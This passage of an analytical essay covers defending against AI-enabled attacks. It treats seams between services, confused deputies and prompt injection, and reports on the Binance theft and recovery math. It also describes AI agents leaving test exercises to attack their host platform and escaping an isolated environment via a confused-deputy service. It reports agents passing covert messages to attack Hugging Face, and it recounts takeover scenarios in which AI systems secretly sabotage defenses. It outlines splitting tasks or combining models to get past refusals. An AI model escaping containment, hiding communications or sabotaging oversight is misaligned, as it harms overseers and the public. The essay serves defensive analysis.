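The attacking program was even narrower than KataGo, having specialized in one opponent, so these experiments don't show that generalists beat specialists. But a general agent could train such a program for each defender it targeted, provided it had a copy to practice against. Go should have favored the defender, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can make only legal moves. Machine-learned filters for language models, which face a far larger range of inputs, have failed in a similar way.

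### When the attacker can change the problem

Narrow training is most useful when the rules are stable, the feedback is clear and the response has to be fast, as in checking files against a fixed policy or applying standard security settings to a known network. A small model can do this work on site, without sending the data elsewhere, and leave a larger model free for cases that need judgment.

An attacker has good reason to avoid problems like these. When defenders blocked the attacking agents in experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some agents left the exercise and targeted the platform running the simulation, its management network and the defender's own computer. In another test, an agent looked up published solutions instead of breaking in. The researchers had to tell the attackers explicitly to stay within the exercise, so the defenders faced opponents under instructions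 not to change the problem. A real attacker wouldn't accept that restriction.

Defenders don't have to rely on narrow training, because they can use the same general models as attackers and limit their permissions instead. Opus 4.6 was both the attacker and the better defender on the company network. A hospital could let a model like that read every log and reset staff passwords but prevent it from changing its own login settings. Changing those settings was the mistake that ended alias2-mini's defense. The model still needs enough permissions to respond effectively. If it can't reset passwords, for example, it can't stop an intruder from using stolen ones.

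Using a publicly available model also gives attackers a copy to practice on. A hospital could retrain its model privately, and an attack developed on the public version might then fail. The original ring attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But that protection may not last against an attacker who understands why an attack works, because people who understood the ring were able to use it to beat both programs.

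## Can an attacker win in the gaps between specialized defenses?

Defensive services with narrow tasks and limited permissions have to pass work to one another. A seam is a point where two of them meet and neither is responsible for what passes between them. The single domain theorem is about an attacker who defeats the defense in some domain, but an attacker who finds a seam may not have to defeat any service at its own task.

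### Three services that did their jobs

Suppose a company has three services. The help desk resets an employee's login if a caller gives the right employee number, date of birth and manager's name. The identity service confirms that whoever logs in has the account's current password. The payment service releases up to $200,000 if the identity service confirms that an authorized employee made the request.

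Suppose Dana is an accountant. A criminal looks up the answers to her security questions and calls the help desk, convincingly imitating her voice. The help desk checks the answers and issues a new password. When the criminal logs in and requests a payment, the identity service correctly confirms that the password is Dana's current one, and the payment service sends the money. Each service met its specification, but no specification required that only Dana could spend money in her name.

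Engineers who verify a large system piece by piece give each component an assumption and a guarantee. A component must meet its guarantee only while its assumption holds, so each guarantee must imply the next component's assumption. Here the help desk guarantees that the caller knew three facts about Dana, while the payment service assumes that anyone with Dana's password is Dana. That guarantee doesn't imply that assumption. A proof checker run on the whole system would reject the step, but three teams could each verify their own service without finding the problem.

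Gaps like this often appear after the services are in place. Suppose a good impostor fools the help desk 2% of the time. That may have been acceptable when a login gave access only to email. If someone later connects payments to the same login, each call becomes worth an average of $4,000 to the impostor, even though the help desk hasn't changed.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority induced it to. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 and illustrated it with an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging information to any file a customer named. The billing file was in the same system directory. A customer who had no permission to change that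 file named it for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's remedy was to require the customer to give the compiler an unforgeable token, called a capability, that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Customers can't get a token for the billing file, so they can't make the compiler overwrite it.

Prompt injection creates a confused deputy too, since the agent follows an outsider's instructions with its user's permissions. Capabilities are harder to apply here because a sentence in an email has no token showing who authorized it.

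### Models that were safe on their own

Attackers can also combine the abilities of several AI systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with 100 programming problems, each paired with three security flaws an attacker might want to hide in the solution. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, could write good programs but refused to add the flaws. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually complied but couldn't write working programs. So the researchers asked Claude to write a secure program, without mentioning any flaw, and then asked Llama to add the flaw.

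Claude alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time, but together they succeeded in 43% of cases. This was the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, so the figures are approximate. Claude produced nothing malicious, so a test of Claude alone would have found it safe.

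Those models are obsolete, and an attacker with a strong enough open model no longer needs to combine models. Jones and colleagues point out that combining models helps only an attacker who can't produce the result alone. An unbounded agent might be more skilled than any service it exploits, so it would have less use for the services' skills than for their permissions.

Later research showed that splitting up a task can also work against a single model. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues divided harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps and got GPT-4o to complete them 87% of the time on average. A small, cheap monitoring model that judged all the steps so far, instead of only the latest one, stopped 93% of such attacks. The same year, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations, partly by giving it small tasks that looked innocent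 out of context. Anthropic could see the whole pattern because the hackers used its service throughout. If they had spread the steps across several companies' models, each company would have seen only part of it.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes how the attack unfolded, based on Binance's first report. In June, a developer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the developer's credentials. But the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.

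In September, an engineer looking for a new job went through a sham recruitment process, which included a video meeting with the head of a fictitious company, and downloaded malicious code onto a computer. On October 20, the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they launched the theft from the second developer's machine, using credentials stolen from the first.

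Binance said in an early statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. It said the attacker had instead gained access to an internal service and submitted withdrawals through it. If that account is right, the service was a confused deputy, because it used its authority to move money for someone who lacked that authority.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding some technical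 details to avoid helping other attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the hackers could have reached the wallet developers without the tool. Either way, the case shows that attackers with no AI of their own can use an AI tool that a company installs for its staff as part of their route.

Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

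### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident involving Hugging Face had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents got out of the environment while trying to solve the test problems.

As Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, their route included an internal service with limited internet access for downloading software. The agents got it to send other requests for them, which made it a confused deputy, and used it to leave one another messages. OpenAI opened a security case on July 5, and its response happened to erase the messages, but the responders didn't know the agents were communicating. By July 8, the agents had found another way to communicate. METR counted 1,206 agents that exchanged over 70,000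 messages, and more than 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Heldt and colleagues add that the agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the break-in for several days. In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) writes that outside researchers called the attack noisy and stoppable.

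In both this case and the Binance theft, some components failed, and the gaps between components made those failures much worse. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and the thieves put malicious code on employees' computers. OpenAI's technical report concludes that monitoring the company already used for its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. That monitoring didn't cover the research systems where the problem arose.

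OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*. It also slowed down developing new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under its new rules, breaking into one internal service should no longer be enough to reach the internet, and staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI said the rules were not a direct response to the incident.

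Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source defensive tools. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's agents, reached real systems during security tests that summer, and that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Would the usual remedies have worked?

Least privilege means giving each service only the permissions its task requires. If Binance's AI tool didn't need control over wallet developers' machines, removing that control would have made the theft much harder. The principle would have helped less at OpenAI, because a service that downloads software needs some internet access.

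Small permissions can also combine into a large one. Suppose service A may write to a folder, service B takes instructions from that folder, and B may move money. Then A can move money through B, although nobody gave A permission to. A program can find all such paths very quickly, even among thousands of services, if it has a complete list of the connections. OpenAI's list would have been incomplete, because nobody had intended the download service to carry messages between agents.

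A rule that covers the whole transaction would deal with the help desk fraud. The identity service returns only a yes or no. If it also returned when and how the account was last reset, the payment service could block any large payment within three days of a telephone reset. The criminal could wait until the fourth day, but Dana would probably notice before then that her password had stopped working. At Binance, a similar rule could have checked whether the credentials and the computer belonged to the same person. That would have stopped the October 29 login, unless developers had a legitimate reason to use one another's machines.

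Shared logs let one team see what another team's service has done. They would help Dana's company connect an unusual telephone call with an unusual payment an hour later. However, OpenAI's responders were already looking at the right service on July 5 but did not understand what the messages meant. Shared logs can also help intruders. In the simulated company network, the attacker read a new password in them.

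The Binance theft is the clearest case for delaying large actions. The thieves emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, and the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A cap of $100 million an hour on everything leaving the wallets would have kept the loss below $400 million. But the cap would have to apply to the wallets themselves. The Straits Times reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking permissions while the theft was under way. A cap also inconveniences customers, who may want to withdraw a lot of money at once when they hear rumors of a theft.

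Finally, a company can give each interface an owner who must approve any change in what one service relies on another to do, though this works only for interfaces the company knows about. When payments moved to the same login, the owner should have asked whether the help desk's three questions were still good enough. An owner might also have asked in June what the hackers could do with the names of Binance's wallet developers, a risk that replacing a computer didn't address.

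Some gaps lie between organizations, where no single company can make someone responsible for covering them. A security company generally has authority only over its clients' computers, and a police force has little power outside its own country. An agent could rent servers in one country, attack a company in a second and send the money to a third, so that investigators in each country would have only part of the evidence.

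### Who watches the whole system?

These remedies work best if a coordinator can see the whole chain of services, but defenders who build one might end up with the kind of broad, powerful system they wanted to avoid. This is the hardest objection to defending with bounded services. To recognize an attack across any gap between services, the coordinator would have to understand what every service does, read all their records and work out what an intelligent opponent might be attempting. It would run continuously, with a task as open-ended as "keep the whole system safe". An attacker who took it over would also learn where the system's weaknesses are.

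But since Drexler's bounds don't limit a service's knowledge, a coordinator could know a great deal and still have very little power to act. Suppose it receives copies of the records but can only alert a person and hold a transaction for up to 24 hours. It can't move money, change passwords or instruct other services. If an attacker persuades it that a fraudulent payment is legitimate, the payment still has to pass every other check, so the company is no worse off than it was without a coordinator, as long as it hasn't relaxed those checks.

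The power to veto can still do harm. A hostile coordinator could hold payroll until someone met its demands, or block the patch for a flaw that an accomplice was using. Defenders can limit the harm by making holds expire, capping their number and letting two people jointly override them. These limits have to be enforced outside the coordinator, by simple software that it can't change and that engineers may be able to verify.

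False alarms are a more ordinary difficulty. If the coordinator examines a million payments a day and wrongly holds one in 1,000, people have to review 1,000 harmless payments every day, which at ten minutes each is full-time work for about 21 people. If there is one real attack a month, they will see about 30,000 false alarms for each real attack and will probably start approving everything. If the coordinator examined only the 500 largest payments each day, there would be about one false alarm every two days, but an attacker would then split a large theft into many small payments, so the coordinator would also have to add up related payments.

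A coordinator with no other powers also can't carry out a response. In the Binance theft, it might have held the first transfers, but somebody still had to revoke the thieves' permissions, and no procedure for that existed yet. Defenders could prepare separate services for such jobs, each able to do one thing, such as cancel a set of credentials, after a person approves it. No single service would then have both broad knowledge and broad power, but there would be a new gap between the coordinator and the services that act on its warnings. If approval takes an hour, those services will act too late to stop an attack that takes four minutes.

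## Which defeats can be recovered from, and which are final?

Binance rebuilt systems after the October theft, but other losses could leave nobody able to rebuild. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines two worlds in which five semi-skilled people can build a weapon of mass destruction in a year. In one, the weapon is a bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. In the other, it is a biological agent that kills billions of people after a single release.

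Suppose 20 teams try in each world, and the police have the same 90% chance of stopping each team in both. In the nuclear world, two teams succeed on average and devastate two cities, but most cities escape. In the biological world, where one success is enough for a final defeat, there is an 88% chance that at least one team succeeds.

### The arithmetic of survival

Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and N the number of independent attempts. If every success does harm H and the victims can repair it, the expected total is N × q × H. That can be a large sum, but a society can budget for it. If one success is final, the important number is the chance of surviving every attempt:

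(1 − q)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (q = 1%), defenders in a recoverable domain suffer one breach on average over 100 attempts. In an irreversible domain, where one breach is final, they have a 37% chance of surviving all 100. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to reduce q to about 0.05%, or to about 0.005% if they faced 1,000 attempts.

Learning widens the difference between recoverable and irreversible domains, because defenders can use what a breach teaches them only if they can recover from it. If q starts at 10% and each breach teaches the defenders enough to halve it, the first breach comes after ten attempts on average, the second after 20 more and the third after another 40. Over those 70 attempts, defenders who learned nothing would have had about seven breaches instead of three.

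A clean record is weak evidence that q, the chance that a single attack succeeds, is low. A defense with a q of 3% has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 attacks, so 100 failed attacks are barely enough to rule out 3%. To be equally confident that q is below 0.05%, the defenders would need about 6,000 failed attacks. Simulated attacks could supply some of these if they resemble real ones.

However, the attempts may not be independent. If every team needs the same rare ingredient, either the controls on it work and nearly all the teams fail, or the controls don't work and one of the first few teams succeeds. Most of the danger then comes from the first few attempts.

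### Five kinds of loss

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The table compares it with four other kinds of attack. The entries are rough judgments, and individual cases vary widely.

| Attack | Speed of harm | Time to detection | What defenders can restore | What they can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data theft | Minutes to days | Hours to months, sometimes never | The systems, but not the secrecy | A lot, from many cases |
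| Ransomware | Hours | Usually hours, once systems stop working | Most operations, in weeks to years | A lot, from many cases |
| Damage to a power grid | Seconds to hours | Almost immediate | Power within hours if equipment survives, or months to years if it doesn't | A fair amount, from few cases |
| Engineered pandemic | Weeks to months | Days to months | Institutions, if enough people survive, but not the dead | A lot, at an enormous price |
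| Seizure of weapons or government | Hours to years | Possibly too late | Perhaps nothing | Little, if the losers never regain power |

How quickly a power grid recovers from an attack can depend heavily on what the attacker breaks. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within hours, partly by closing switches by hand. But utilities often wait two years or more for a large transformer. An attacker who destroyed many of them at once could cause a blackout that outlasted a region's stocks of fuel and medicine.

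Seizures of government have often been reversed. Human dictators depend on soldiers who may change sides, they have foreign enemies, and they eventually die. An AI system that controlled its own robots and had no remaining rivals would have none of these weaknesses.

### How a car company recovered

In early September 2025, the British luxury carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) discovered a cyberattack and shut down all its systems worldwide. Its factories began to restart on October 8, and production was back to normal by mid-November, about ten weeks after the shutdown. JLR (2025) reported £196 million in costs from the attack for the quarter ending in September. Revenue that quarter fell by 24% from a year earlier, though the company was also phasing out old Jaguar models.

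The JLR attack cost the UK an estimated £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organizations, according to the nonprofit Cyber Monitoring Centre (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Hallam (2025) reports in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* that, at about $2.5 billion, it was the most economically damaging cyberattack Britain had ever had.

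JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) calls the shutdown a precaution. The company accepted weeks of lost production to avoid a possibly worse outcome, which it could do because people can wait for a car. A hospital or a power company has much less freedom to shut down.

JLR also had a lot of outside help. It arranged a £2 billion bridge loan in September and a £1.5 billion commercial loan, guaranteed by the UK government's export credit agency, in October. It offered suppliers early payment through a £500 million financing scheme. If the same attack had stopped every large manufacturer and bank at once, JLR would have had trouble finding a lender. A loss is easier to recover from when the rest of society is still working, but an unbounded agent could attack the victim and its helpers at the same time.

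### When attackers target the recovery

The British Library has recovered much more slowly. Its report *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes how the ransomware gang Rhysida entered its network in October 2023. An hour after the first trace of the intruders, a monitoring system automatically blocked suspicious activity. Staff scanned the network, examined the logs and found nothing obviously malicious, so they reset a password and unblocked the account. Two days later, 440 gigabytes of data left the network at 1:30 in the morning, and at 7:35 an employee couldn't log in.

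The gang encrypted files and destroyed servers to prevent the Library from restoring them. The Library had safe copies of its digital collections, but no working equipment to put them on. Many of its older programs wouldn't run on the secure replacements, or their makers no longer supported them. According to Parallel Parliament's *British Library* (2025), a government minister said in July 2025 that the Library had needed to rebuild its entire technology infrastructure. Digital Humanities Now's *British Library boss* (2026) reports that the Library's interim chief executive still described it as "recovering" nearly two and a half years after the attack.

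When the Library refused to pay, the gang put the stolen data up for auction and then published it. The Library can replace its servers, but nobody can make that data private again.

Attackers commonly go after backups too. Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* describes a survey of 2,974 professionals whose organizations had been hit by ransomware. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* reports that 94% of them said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. Recovery cost eight times as much when the attackers succeeded. Sophos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The loss of backups also probably doesn't explain the whole difference in cost, because organizations that lose their backups may have weak security in other ways.

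NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests blocking every request to change or delete a backup. A bounded service can do this without telling an attacker from an administrator. But a patient agent could corrupt the records before the service copies them. If a hospital keeps backups for 90 days and an intruder has been quietly altering medical records for 100 days, every backup contains false records.

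### Can anyone defend against an unknown pathogen?

Unlike most cyberattacks, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, infections would pass eight billion in about 79 days. A real epidemic slows down as people change their behavior and fewer remain to infect, but it can still spread faster than vaccines.

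The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Manufacturers then have to produce billions of doses, and health workers have to deliver them. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against Covid-19 began, well over half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

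Some defenses work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. Ventilation and filters remove particles from the air, whatever they contain. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, kills microbes but barely penetrates skin. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria into it. Ventilation already replaced the air three times an hour, and the lamps had the same effect as another 184 air changes an hour. The number of live bacteria in the air fell by 98%. The effect on infections would be smaller, because people standing close together can breathe in each other's germs before the light kills them.

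Masks protect people at close range too. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 mask reduces the wearer's exposure to airborne particles about tenfold. Its material filters out at least 95% of test particles, but some air leaks in around the edges. If reusable masks cost $30 each, equipping 50 million workers who supply food, water and power would cost $1.5 billion, less than the attack on JLR cost Britain.

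Monitoring can reveal an outbreak earlier. Standard PCR tests detect genetic sequences that scientists already know. Broader sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of air or wastewater, so analysts can look for an unfamiliar sequence that keeps doubling. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak when 1 person in 1,000 is infected, instead of 16, gives 12 more days of warning.

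In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that cleaner air could cut disease transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplying these estimates gives an 18-fold reduction, and his stated range is 10 to 20.

Buterin thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one. An 18-fold reduction would be just about enough. But a tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would leave 1.2 to 1.8 new infections per case, and measles would keep spreading.

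If half of all transmission happens in homes where nobody has improved the air, the fourfold reduction shrinks to 1.6-fold and the total to about sevenfold. That could still stop a disease like the original strain of Covid-19, whose patients infected roughly three others each, but not measles. An attacker who knew about the defenses could also design a pathogen that spreads through food or insects. Buterin acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover mirror-image bacteria.

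### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, a dominant AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin objected that the scenario gives one side extraordinary powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. That is plausible if the AI has a lot to lose,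 but less so if it expects its developers to shut it down soon.

His argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable everyone's defenses by hacking, and does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin also prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". A powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for attack, but it would gain little by taking over an air filter. Buterin differs here from Drexler, whose program depends on watching untrustworthy actors.

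Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. He accepted that a trustworthy rival AI could prepare countermeasures in time but doubted that one would exist. He expected the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors before they had learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He thought even a loyal AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader might invent an attack the loyal AI hadn't considered. He added that protecting France's power grid against hacking wouldn't save France from an army of robots built in the United States and China.

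Tom Davidson, a researcher in the discussion, replied that six months matters less when new physical infrastructure takes years to build. Slow construction helps the defenders most if they start early, because filters installed in advance keep working whichever AI later takes the lead. Drexler's plan also requires defenders to start early.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised the possibility that the best AI systems could all secretly be on the same side and sabotage the work on defenses that would stop them, either by not developing those defenses or by developing poor versions. Davidson suggested asking human experts separately for their 50 best ideas, so that it would look suspicious if the AI left out an important one. Kokotajlo expected that people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious, and that the AI would keep funding impressive projects that didn't threaten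 its plans.

The danger of sabotage depends on how easily a product can be tested. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter, even one designed by an AI they distrust. A treatment that alters the immune system is far harder to check, because a harmful effect might take years to appear.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over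 a decade.

Bostrom describes the present way of governing as one in which police can't reliably stop small groups from acting, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The more damage a single incident would do, the more difficult it can be to carry out while still leaving the world vulnerable. That is why the same five-person team seriously threatens cities in the nuclear world and civilization in the biological one.

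The hypothesis also covers dangers that don't come from fanatics. A technology might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or reward millions of people for small actions that add up to a disaster. An experiment could also go catastrophically wrong.

Bostrom says that preventing such disasters in general would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. For weapons that small groups could build, this might mean watching everyone in real time. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

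Better defenses can also move a technology out of the black category. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable, so cheap masks and clean air could make some pathogens survivable without universal surveillance. He thinks there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons.

### Would smaller failures come first?

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people will get only one try at controlling an AI capable of killing everyone. They can experiment on weaker systems, but those systems can't kill everyone, so their behavior may not show what a stronger one will do. If the first system that can kill everyone does so, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. The argument applies to defensive services too, because the first decisive contest would be against an agent more capable than any they have beaten.

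The usual reply is that people will see many smaller problems along the way and learn from them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this the best skeptical response and gives the example of the ozone hole, which led to an international treaty against the chemicals that caused it. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but worries that AI abilities may later jump faster than institutions can adapt. Officials can fail to foresee such jumps, as when Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

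In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, written before he had read Buterin's reply, Yudkowsky argued more generally that disasters often don't lead to preparation. Even after Covid-19, he wrote, governments didn't shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defenses. He overlooked a May 2025 US executive order that suspended federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind, although it came five years after the pandemic began. A month after his comment, the US health department started winding down 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines.

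A patient agent might also give no warning, because it would hide until it was confident of winning. But developers replace their models often, so an agent that expected to be replaced within months might attack before it was ready, and a less capable agent might overestimate its chances. If such attacks failed, they would be the most useful warnings defenders could get.

How much warnings help depends on how much people learn from them. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of causing a serious but survivable failure, which serves as a warning, and a 0.05% chance of being fatal. The chance that a warning comes before a fatal attack is then about 95%. If nobody learns anything, a fatal attack still happens eventually. If each warning halves the chance that a later attack is fatal, the total risk over all future attacks is about 9%. If each warning cuts that chance by a tenth, the total risk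 is about 39%.

Companies can learn fairly quickly from failures in their own systems, as OpenAI did when it overhauled its research systems after the Hugging Face incident. Governments have been much slower to prepare for the next pandemic, where a single failure could do far more harm.
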